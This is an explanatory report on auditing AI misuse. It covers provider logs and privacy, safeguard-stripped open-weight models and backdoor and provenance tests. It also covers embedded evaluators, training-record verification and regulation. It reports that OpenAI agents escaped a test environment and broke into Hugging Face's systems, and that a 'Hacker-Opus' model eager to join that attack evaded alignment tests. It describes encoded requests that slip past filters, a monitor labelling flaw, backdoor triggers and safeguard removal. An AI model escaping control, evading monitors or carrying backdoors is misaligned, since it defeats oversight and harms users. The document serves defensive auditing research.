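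Some operations also divide their work between AI providers. A Chinese studio ran over 20 dating apps in which AI characters pretended to be people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while models from other providers suggested replies for human workers and produced images. No single conversation revealed the deception, and each provider's logs contained only part of the operation. When one provider's model refuses a request, the user may also seek help elsewhere, and the first provider's logs can't show this. The research platform that was discovered in May 2026, for example, later began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

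Other text is logged, but investigators can learn little from reading it. The experiments on encoded requests showed that fine-tuned models can converse in codes that an ordinary filter can't read. If such a conversation is stored, investigators may be able to decode it later by working out the code or questioning the tuned model about it. Plain language can also hide information. For example, a researcher who worked on toxins asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

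Finally, a log records nothing that happens outside the conversation. One user asked Claude for help with supplier searches, price requests and tender documents, all of which looked mundane. In Anthropic's assessment, the requests were harmful because the goods were for Russian government and defence customers. When people run models on their own machines, the provider has no logs.

### The privacy case for keeping less

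Longer retention would close some of these gaps, but it would also expose many people who have done nothing wrong. Users tell AI models about their health, their families and their employers' secrets. Conversations that a provider keeps can be stolen, misread by an investigator or put to a new use years later.

Classifier errors make the problem worse. Anthropic's classifiers often flagged job applications by mistake, possibly because they contain much personal information. If a flag leads to longer storage or human review, these mistakes most affect the people whose messages were the most private.

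Logs can also expose people who never chose to deal with the provider, as happened in the distillation cases. When Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed their own users' conversations to Claude, Anthropic received names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords. Its investigators found signs of serious abuse there, including police surveillance, but they also had access to the data of hundreds of ordinary users who thought they were talking to another company's model. Stored conversations can also be sold, and SenseTime, another of the accused companies, bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded.

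Summaries such as Clio's partly protect users' privacy. For general research, Clio prompts its models to leave out private details, drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and uses another model to check the results. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in any group. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal privacy guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

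In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the research version's minimum group size and final privacy check so that it can find small groups and identify their members. It protects privacy instead by limiting access to a few authorised staff. Users have to trust the company's internal rules, which they can't inspect.

Anthropic argues that providers need at least basic data retention and information about who their customers are to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. The research platform's operator used zero data retention to hide the content of its requests, which supports the argument in that narrow field but is weaker support for storing everyone's conversations. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

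## Models altered outside any provider's control

When someone downloads an open-weight model and alters it on their own machine, no provider keeps a job record or interaction logs, and outsiders can examine the weights only if that person publishes them. Many people do, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models.

### Models that advertise their missing safeguards

In May 2026, the Financial Times investigated a publicly available tool that removes safeguards from open-weight models. Its article also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The newspaper altered Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. In tests it ran with Alice, an AI safety company, altered models answered requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

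The tool's creator, who has an interest in its success, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded those models 13 million times. The number of users could be much smaller than the number of downloads, because one person may download a model many times.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides a rough independent check on the first figure. The researchers searched Hugging Face for keywords, went through the pages of 15 prolific uploaders, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. They found 3,471 original altered models from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. The rate rose from about 89 originals per month before the tool appeared to about 338 per month afterwards. At that rate, roughly 1,500 originals made by all methods appeared in the tool's first four and a half months, less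 than half the number its creator attributed to the tool alone by May. He may have included copies, later models or models that the search missed. No person checked GPT-5's classifications, so the error in 10a Labs' count is also unknown.

Other counts differ mainly because they include different things. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) give totals based on how the hub lists or tags its models. 10a Labs also cites two 2025 academic studies, one by Sokhansanj and one by Lin and colleagues.

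| Source | Altered models | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Originals only, to early March 2026 |
| The tool's creator | Over 3,500 | One tool, to May 2026 |
| WXXI News | Over 6,000 | One method of removal, May 2026 (about 600 in 2024) |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three tags, July 2026 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Models on Hugging Face, 2025 |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,000 | Models found by a learned classifier, 2025 |

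Most of these counts are possible only because uploaders, who want people to find their models, state in the name or tags that safeguards are missing. An auditor can find such models with a text search and hardly needs to inspect their weights. The labels may exaggerate how completely the safeguards were removed, since the models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others, and Stokel-Walker questions how the hub applies its content policy. By the time a model is removed, other users have often copied it. The originals in 10a Labs' data had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, made mostly by people other than the original's producer. One account that had published 936 copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs says that these models persist elsewhere, though it doesn't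 count how many.

A hub that wanted to reduce the supply of altered models would achieve more by acting against the copiers than against the original producers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, while at least 1,055 producers made the originals, and 61% of those producers published only one. But the large copiers also convert ordinary models. One of the three has published more than 26,000 models, most with their safeguards intact.

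It is also hard to tell what people do with altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend them. GPT-5 classified 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Auditors of fine-tuning jobs face the same ambiguity, but they have a customer they can ask.

Some altered models do have a provider. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers them through a web browser or an API, for security testing among other uses. Such a company could keep logs, and an investigator with legal powers could demand them. However, the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so its logs might not identify the user.

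### Hidden changes and the person who downloads them

Someone who downloads an openly altered model gets what they wanted, and any victims are other people. A hidden backdoor, by contrast, harms the downloader. For example, a firm might build its customer service on a model that someone has trained to leak data when a certain phrase appears.

This victim, the downloader, is in some ways easier to protect. The downloader wants the audit to succeed, has all the weights, and can choose another model if the result looks bad, so a false alarm does far less harm than when a provider wrongly accuses a customer.

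#### Malware scans

Hubs routinely check for malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file each time an uploader changes a repository and warns users if it finds an unsafe one. Since October 2025, it has also displayed results from VirusTotal (2025), a file-scanning service.

Code can hide in a model file because some formats store instructions as well as numbers. One such format, Pickle, can run code while the file loads, before the model produces any output. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%).

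Hugging Face's scanner for these files wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless ones (25.1%). All 21 files in the sample that the hub had labelled unsafe were in fact harmless. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows what each instruction would do instead of only looking for suspicious names. On their own benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones.

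Even a perfect malware scanner would miss a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model in a format that stores only numbers contains no malicious code. The downloader can learn from a clean scan that loading the model won't harm the computer, but not how the model will behave.

#### Tests of descent

Someone who downloads a model and wants to compare its weights with those of its base model first needs to know which base model it came from. The uploader may not name the base model, or may name the wrong one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

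Their tool works out the parent from the weights. It reads a sample from the suspect model, 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, and compares it with samples from known base models. Because it chooses the positions by a fixed rule, it reads the same places in any two models of the same shape. One of its measures is the cosine similarity of the two samples x and y:

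cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity between a model and the one it was derived from is close to 1, while for two models trained separately it is near 0. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool combines this with three other measures into a probability. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above, and labels the evidence inconclusive between 0.50 and 0.90. In a test on 13 real models with well-documented origins, it picked the right parent every time and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong ones. Even if those comparisons were independent, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence.

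The same samples can show what went into a merge, a model that someone has made by averaging the weights of others. If y is the merged model's sample and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are its parents' samples, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

The tool looks for the proportions α that fit best. For one merge whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the auditor has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions.

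Other researchers have had similar success with different measures. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs of models, this method distinguished pairs with a common base from pairs that merely belonged to the same series, and both from unrelated pairs.

A regulator may be able to query a model but not download it, as when a hosted service sells access to altered models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether such a model descends from a particular parent. The tester sends the same random prompts to both models and measures how often they produce the same next token, then compares the suspect model with unrelated models as controls. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts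 and the closest control on 400. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the suspect probably descends from that parent. In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the method found 80% to 90% of true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it reported were correct.

None of these tests is reliable against someone who disguises a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues mainly tested against people who weren't trying to evade detection, and Bin Adil and Aamir expect determined evasion to succeed. Comparing weights also can't reveal distillation, because the copy need not share any weights with the original.

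A downloader who knows which model another was derived from can use that parent as the base model required for weight-based trigger searches. A hub can use the same information to find the descendants of a model that turns out to be faulty. However, knowing the parent doesn't show whether a model is harmful.

#### Backdoor tests that use only the model's answers

Someone who downloads a model and can't identify its base model can still prompt it to look for a backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (August 2026) tested a simple way to do this. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then used each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They hoped the text would drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning and eventually trigger the backdoor.

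Researchers put backdoors into six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights, then ran 20 chains on each backdoored model and each clean original. They used a keyword check to look for signs of 11 kinds of attack in the answers.

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Chains flagged, up to ten steps | 23 of 120 | 2 of 120 |
| Models flagged, up to ten steps | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Chains flagged, up to four steps | 13 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
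| Models flagged, up to four steps | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

By comparison, repeating the same prompt ten times exposed a backdoor from only one of 120 starting points. Even if each chain had a 5% chance of exposing a backdoor, 20 independent chains would expose one 64% of the time.

A downloader has to accept or reject a whole model, and the test wrongly flagged one clean model in six. Hasan and Hossain emphasise a different measure, that 92% of the flagged chains came from backdoored models. Both wrongly flagged chains came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. The only chain that exposed the backdoored Llama-3.2 was also in the surveillance category, so that detection might be partly due to the same weakness in the keyword check.

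Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and kept all five detections. But the researchers chose that limit after seeing the results, and would need to test it on new models to confirm that it works.

A bigger doubt is that backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, compared with the 1% to 3% that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. The model appears to produce triggers in the loop because it starts writing the kind of message a user would send, and most user messages in its training contained a trigger. With far fewer such examples, this might rarely happen. If the chance per chain fell to 0.5%, for instance, 20 chains would find the backdoor less than 10% of the time.

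Downloaders with more access to a model can use stronger detection methods. Hasan and Hossain cite BAIT, a 2025 method that searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger and needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token. It reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, but attackers who know how it works can evade it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Whether auditing hosted services is still worthwhile depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. If a customer can get the same help by downloading an altered open-weight model, rejecting their fine-tuning job only inconveniences them.

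Open models have historically taken six to 12 months to close in on the leading closed ones, according to the Financial Times. The gap still existed in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot itself says that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models", although his company sells protection against the attacks he was warning about.

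Removing the safeguards adds almost nothing to this delay. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Hardware may add more delay, because the best open-weight models need much larger machines than the good laptop that can run a model with 3 to 8 billion weights, the size of about 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data. But anyone willing to pay can avoid that obstacle by using a service that hosts altered versions of large models.

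On one view, auditing a hosted service only delays misuse. This view is most convincing for fine-tuning jobs, because the closed models that customers can tune are not the newest. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, one of the last models its existing customers can still fine-tune, in April 2025. If the usual lag between closed and open-weight models applies, open-weight models had caught up with it by April 2026, and a customer who fails OpenAI's checks now loses little by tuning an open-weight model instead.

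The opposing view is that audits still protect the strongest models, and that each new closed model renews their lead over open ones. This argument applies more to monitoring how models are used than to auditing fine-tuning jobs. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude even though thousands of altered models were available, and the operator of the banned biology platform came back within days. Both evidently thought the closed model was worth the risk of detection.

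The value of a delay of six to 12 months depends on the kind of harm. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can give defenders access first, so that they can repair many of the flaws before an open-weight model finds them. Knowledge of how to make a toxin doesn't become less dangerous in the meantime, so in that case a delay helps only if governments use it to prepare.

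Developers of open-weight models can also try to keep the most dangerous abilities out of what they release. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago doubts that removing such material is enough to make a model safe, and warns that a model without this knowledge may not recognise when someone is using it for harm.

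## Proposed changes to auditing and the evidence for them

No change to auditing will let auditors examine a model that someone alters and runs in private. On hosted services and public hubs, though, auditors could learn more from the evidence they hold, and outsiders could find out how well the audits work.

### Joining evidence across stages

If an auditor notices an odd marker in 1% of a customer's training file, that is too little to justify rejecting the job, but the auditor can use it to choose prompts for testing the finished model. If those tests are inconclusive, the provider can release the model and have its monitor look for the marker in the interaction logs. The auditor would lose these leads by starting afresh at each stage.

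Egler and colleagues tested the first of these steps, and their agent did best when it used the training data to decide what to test. The second step, from testing to monitoring, is so far supported mostly by argument.

Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that no single safeguard is enough. They advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters during use and continuous monitoring. How much each layer adds depends on whether it catches what the others missed:

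share missed by both checks = m₁ × m₂|₁

Here m₁ is the share of harmful jobs that the first check misses, and m₂|₁ is the share of those missed jobs that the second check also misses. If the two checks err independently, m₂|₁ equals the second check's miss rate across all harmful jobs. Two checks that each miss 40% of harmful jobs would then miss 16% together.

Some harmful jobs are harder to detect than others, and this alone means that the checks don't miss jobs independently. For example, among 100 harmful jobs, each check might miss 10% of the 50 that are obvious and 70% of the 50 that are well disguised.

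| Harmful jobs | Missed by the first check | Missed by the second check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 obvious | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 disguised | 35 | 35 | 24.5 |
| All 100 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Each check still misses 40% overall, but together they miss 25% rather than 16%. If both missed exactly the same cases, they would together miss 40%, and the second check would add nothing. OpenAI's moderation tool recognised almost none of the encoded requests in Youstra and colleagues' experiment, so a provider that ran it on the training file and again on every message would gain almost nothing against a customer who encoded requests this way. Combining the tool with a probe of the model's internal activity would work better because the probe uses different evidence.

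Using two checks also increases false alarms. If either check can flag a job and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs, together they may flag almost 2%, or about 2,000 of 99,900. It is usually better to use the first check's finding to decide what the second looks for than to count both results as votes.

An early finding can also bias every later check. The agents that replayed the 2025 auditing game often failed because they fixated on their first hypothesis. A provider can guard against this by running some later tests without showing the tester the earlier findings. The tests are cheap, at about $1 for a simple audit. Loss of privacy is a bigger drawback, since the provider has to keep the customer's file, or at least the findings from it, for as long as the model is in use.

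### Deeper access for outside auditors

A regulator with an ordinary customer account can do little more than query a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts an auditor's access into levels, which can readily be applied to fine-tuning.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in a fine-tuning audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Questioning the suspect model |
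| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as word probabilities | Comparing how probable two models find an answer |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure, but no copy of the weights | Training a probe on the provider's machines |
| White-box | Everything inside the model | Computing the weight difference |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, settings and internal test results | Reading the training file and the job record |

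Their first argument against relying on black-box access is that an auditor can't try enough inputs to find backdoors and other rare failures. Black-box access also doesn't let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it. A tuned model might look safe only because the provider's filter blocks its answers, and that protection would be lost if the weights leaked. Finally, a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

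*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that audits require. Black-box tests show how the system itself behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than handing over the model's internals. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, because a minimum need not be enough. Neither view settles which further access is worth its risks.

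The experiments suggest that auditors of fine-tuning jobs should have access to the training file. In the auditing games, white-box tools gave mixed results, whereas agents that could read the training data did far better than agents that could only question the model. Sharing the file doesn't expose the provider's weights, but it does expose the customer's data, so a regulator would need confidentiality rules before asking for it.

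Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of one system over a fixed period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Publishing the level would help readers judge how much to trust a clean result. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had.

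#### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works at a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, compares this arrangement with on-site inspection in banking, nuclear power and meat production. The paper covers the risks of AI that developers use internally, not customers' fine-tuning jobs, but many of the questions are the same: whether monitoring covers all the activity, how often its flags are right, and what staff do about them.

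In the first trial in March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's monitoring of its own agents. The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a labelling flaw that let some traffic escape the monitor. METR called this flaw highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that such access can reveal weaknesses that remote testing would miss.

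The second trial went less smoothly. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him at greater length.

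In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that they can publish without approval, subject to redactions of such things as customer data and some details of model architecture. Other evaluators have less freedom, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a lowest tier whose members need Anthropic's permission to publish.

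OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
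- METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive source code, monitoring systems and training data, among other things, depending on the task.

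Critics say this falls short of the September promise. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and is glad that the work is happening at all, but also thinks the agreements don't meet the pledge.

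None of the announced assignments covers customers' fine-tuning jobs. But a team with this sort of access could answer questions that no outsider can today, such as what share of jobs a service rejects and how many of those rejections a careful human reviewer would uphold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a suitable format, in which the developer makes a specific safety claim and the evaluators try to confirm or refute it. For example, a tuning service could claim that its checks stop 80% of known kinds of harmful job while rejecting fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

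Developers mainly worry that assessors will leave with trade secrets or embarrassing findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures used in other industries, including company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and waiting periods before an assessor may join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These clauses could defeat the purpose of the assessments, since the public would then see mostly the favourable ones. Staffing is a harder constraint, because few organisations are qualified to do this work and each new assessment takes people away from other research.

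### Records that prove how a model was trained

An auditor who reads a training file has to trust that the model was trained on it. A hosted provider can be sure, because it runs the training itself. A regulator who doubts the provider's records cannot be sure, and neither can someone who downloads a stranger's model with a dataset that supposedly produced it.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure by which a trainer can convince an auditor that a given dataset led to a given set of weights:

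1. The trainer puts each record through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the record changes. The codes, combined with a number that the trainer picks, determine a random seed, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the records.
2. The trainer runs the training and saves a copy of the weights, or checkpoint, at regular intervals.
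3. The trainer gives the auditor the data, the settings and all the checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it. This stops a dishonest trainer from choosing a convenient starting point or arranging the data to reach weights decided in advance.
5. The auditor takes a small sample of records and tests whether the model memorised each one at the right time.
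6. The auditor looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, then retrains the suspicious stretches to see whether the reported data really lead from one checkpoint to the next.

The fifth step relies on a pattern that the researchers found in language models. A model does slightly better on a record it has just seen than on records it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For a record d and a checkpoint W, they measure

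M(d, W) = average error on unseen records − error on d

Suppose the average error on unseen records is 3.0 at two successive checkpoints, while the error on record d falls from 3.0 to 2.8. M, the average error on unseen records minus the error on d, has then risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model was trained on d between those checkpoints. If the trainer had invented the second checkpoint, most of the sampled records would show no such rise.

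Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, saving 18 checkpoints. On a 1% sample of the data, their new tests used 1.3% as much computing power as the training, not counting any retraining. The tests detected training histories that the researchers had spliced together from two runs and histories with artificial checkpoints in the middle.

Undeclared data were harder to find. The memorisation test can't detect them, since an auditor can't test records the trainer has concealed. Retraining did reveal the change when the researchers added 5% computer code to one of the 18 stretches. But retraining is expensive, and an auditor without a lead has to choose stretches at random. If only one stretch had been altered, two random picks would include it 11% of the time. If half the stretches contained undeclared data, two picks would include at least one of them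 76% of the time.

The researchers say that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. This is a serious weakness in an audit of fine-tuning, because ten examples were enough to remove a model's refusals in 2023. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the trainer doesn't know the data in advance.

Fine-tuning runs are small enough that an auditor could repeat them. The average job in Egler and colleagues' study cost $120. Choi and colleagues rule out repeating the whole training of a large model, because a government would need as much computing power as all developers combined. Even with fine-tuning, small differences between machines mean that an honest repeat gives slightly different weights. The auditor would have to allow for this, and the effect of a few hidden examples might fall within the tolerance. The method also needs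 at least two checkpoints for each pass through the data, but Microsoft's service saves only one.

Auditing also requires access to the trainer's confidential data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to test these files without the auditor seeing them. The trainer first gives the auditor hashes, which commit the trainer to particular files without disclosing them. The files then go to a closed group of computers that runs the auditor's tests, has no permanent storage and cannot communicate with the outside world.

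#### Signatures and attestation

A signed model history is a simpler record. Whoever trains or alters a model publishes the hash of the parent model, the hash of the new one and perhaps the hash of the dataset, and signs the entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed the files since. If every step has an entry, a downloader can trace a model back to its origin. This would help on public hubs, where most models have no documented parent.

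A signature identifies who made a claim about the training but doesn't prove the claim. Hardware attestation is meant to prove it. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which program ran, on which inputs, and with what result. The auditor then needs to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the key, but not the trainer.

People with something to hide can refuse to sign anything, or can use chips that lack this feature. A hub could label unsigned models, and a company could refuse to use them. These measures would protect cautious downloaders but wouldn't stop people who want a model without safeguards from using one.

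#### Why an authentic record is not enough

Even a perfect record proves only which data and settings produced the weights. The mathematics problems that weakened refusals in the *RefusalGuard* experiments would pass every authenticity test, and so would number lists that transmit a trait from one model to another. An auditor would still have to judge whether the data are dangerous. But the record prevents a dishonest trainer from showing the auditor the wrong file, which makes every test that starts from the data more trustworthy.

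### Checking the customer

Customer verification gives a provider evidence about the person, whose intentions it can't determine from data and weights. The provider may ask for proof of identity, an employer's confirmation or a description of the project, and then decide which services each customer can use. GovAI lists access control among the five main safeguards against extreme misuse, alongside monitoring, tests before release and two kinds of intervention in training.

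Verification can also make the existing audits more useful. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, 100 of them harmful, the audit flagged about 1,055 jobs, of which only 56 were harmful. Now suppose that verified customers submit 90,000 of the jobs and only ten of those are harmful.

| Customers | Jobs | Harmful jobs | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
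| Verified | 90,000 | 10 | 6 | 900 | 0.6% |
| Unverified | 10,000 | 90 | 51 | 99 | 34% |

Reviewers who started with the unverified customers would read 150 flags and find 51 of the 56 harmful jobs that the audit caught. A flag is now more likely to indicate a harmful job if the customer is unverified, although the audit itself is no better than before.

The gain depends on keeping attackers out of the verified group. If 45 of the 90 harmful jobs moved there, reviewers of the unverified group would find only 25. In known cases, attackers have used both fraudulent accounts and keys stolen from legitimate customers, so there is some reason for concern.

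Verification may still be worthwhile because false identities cost money and leave traces. Shared payment methods helped Anthropic link accounts in the distillation campaigns. Verification also supports monitors that add up what each user has obtained, since these depend on tracing requests to one person. The evidence comes from case reports, and no controlled test shows how much misuse verification prevents.

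Verification also burdens honest customers. Students, small firms and people in countries with poor identity records may find it hard to prove who they are, and some researchers have good reasons not to disclose their projects. A provider can limit this burden by asking for more evidence only where the possible harm is greater, such as for models that are strong in biology. Verification would help some customers. The Microsoft customer whose classifier needed violent examples could have explained the project to a reviewer instead of being rejected automatically.

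Tiers can also weaken an audit if providers exempt trusted customers from monitoring. The banned biology platform, for example, reached Claude through a service that stored no conversations. A provider that gives trusted customers both stronger models and fewer checks relies almost entirely on having verified them correctly.

### Testing the auditors

Tuning services don't publish their error rates, so customers, regulators and perhaps the providers themselves can't tell whether a new check is an improvement. An outside team could measure them by planting test cases, as with interaction logs. It would submit harmful and harmless jobs, count the mistakes and then destroy the harmful models.

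A check can run routinely without anyone knowing how often it misses problems, as two recent examples at Anthropic show. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model known as "Hacker-Opus", even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also reviews training environments for incentives that might teach a model to seek power, but it has acknowledged that it has not measured how well this review works and that some faulty environments got through. Neither example involves a customer's job.

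The harmless jobs matter as much as the harmful ones. If 300 different harmless jobs all passed, the team could be 95% confident that the false positive rate was below 1%. If the audit caught 56 of 100 planted harmful jobs, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 46% to 66%. At $120 per job, training all 400 would cost $48,000. Showing a false positive rate below 0.06% would take roughly 5,300 harmless jobs and cost $636,000. A large provider could afford either test. Finding thousands of realistic and varied datasets would probably be harder than paying for the training.

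A single test goes out of date quickly because attackers adapt. Khilar's method for finding triggers failed once the attacker knew which layers it scanned, and Huang and colleagues' reward test missed more when the adversary knew about it. A provider should repeat the test after researchers publish a new attack, and report the results for old and new attacks separately, because an average could hide a complete failure against the new one.

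Published error rates could help attackers choose a method if the figures identify a particular weakness, and providers might object to publishing them for that reason. To reduce this risk, a provider could publish rates for broad classes of attack, wait until it has repaired a specific fault before describing it, and keep the test jobs secret. Keeping the jobs secret also makes it harder for the provider to tune its checks to the test, as the sealed models did for the research teams in TrojAI.

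A problem that is harder to fix is that the detection rate covers only attacks the testers thought of, as is also true when testers plant misuse in logs. Testing on jobs from real customers who turned out to be malicious would help, but only providers have those jobs.

### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Its law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the same section of the law. The audit requirement doesn't oblige anyone to examine individual fine-tuning jobs, but if a developer promised in its framework to screen them, the auditor might have to check whether it did.

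California's AB 1405, which the state legislature took up in 2025, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting misconduct. The register could make it easier to find qualified auditors and exclude dishonest ones. The bill doesn't require developers or tuning services to have anything audited, so it applies to a fine-tuning job only if another rule requires an audit of that job.

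The European Union's AI Act can apply to someone who modifies a model, but only if the modification is very large. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 generally treat a person who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The provider's duties, such as documentation, then cover the modification.

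Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold, because the computing power used to train a given model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. A job with 10 million tokens uses one 500,000th of that amount, and the ten-example jobs of 2023 were smaller still. The threshold measures how much computing power a change uses, which has little to do with how dangerous the change is.

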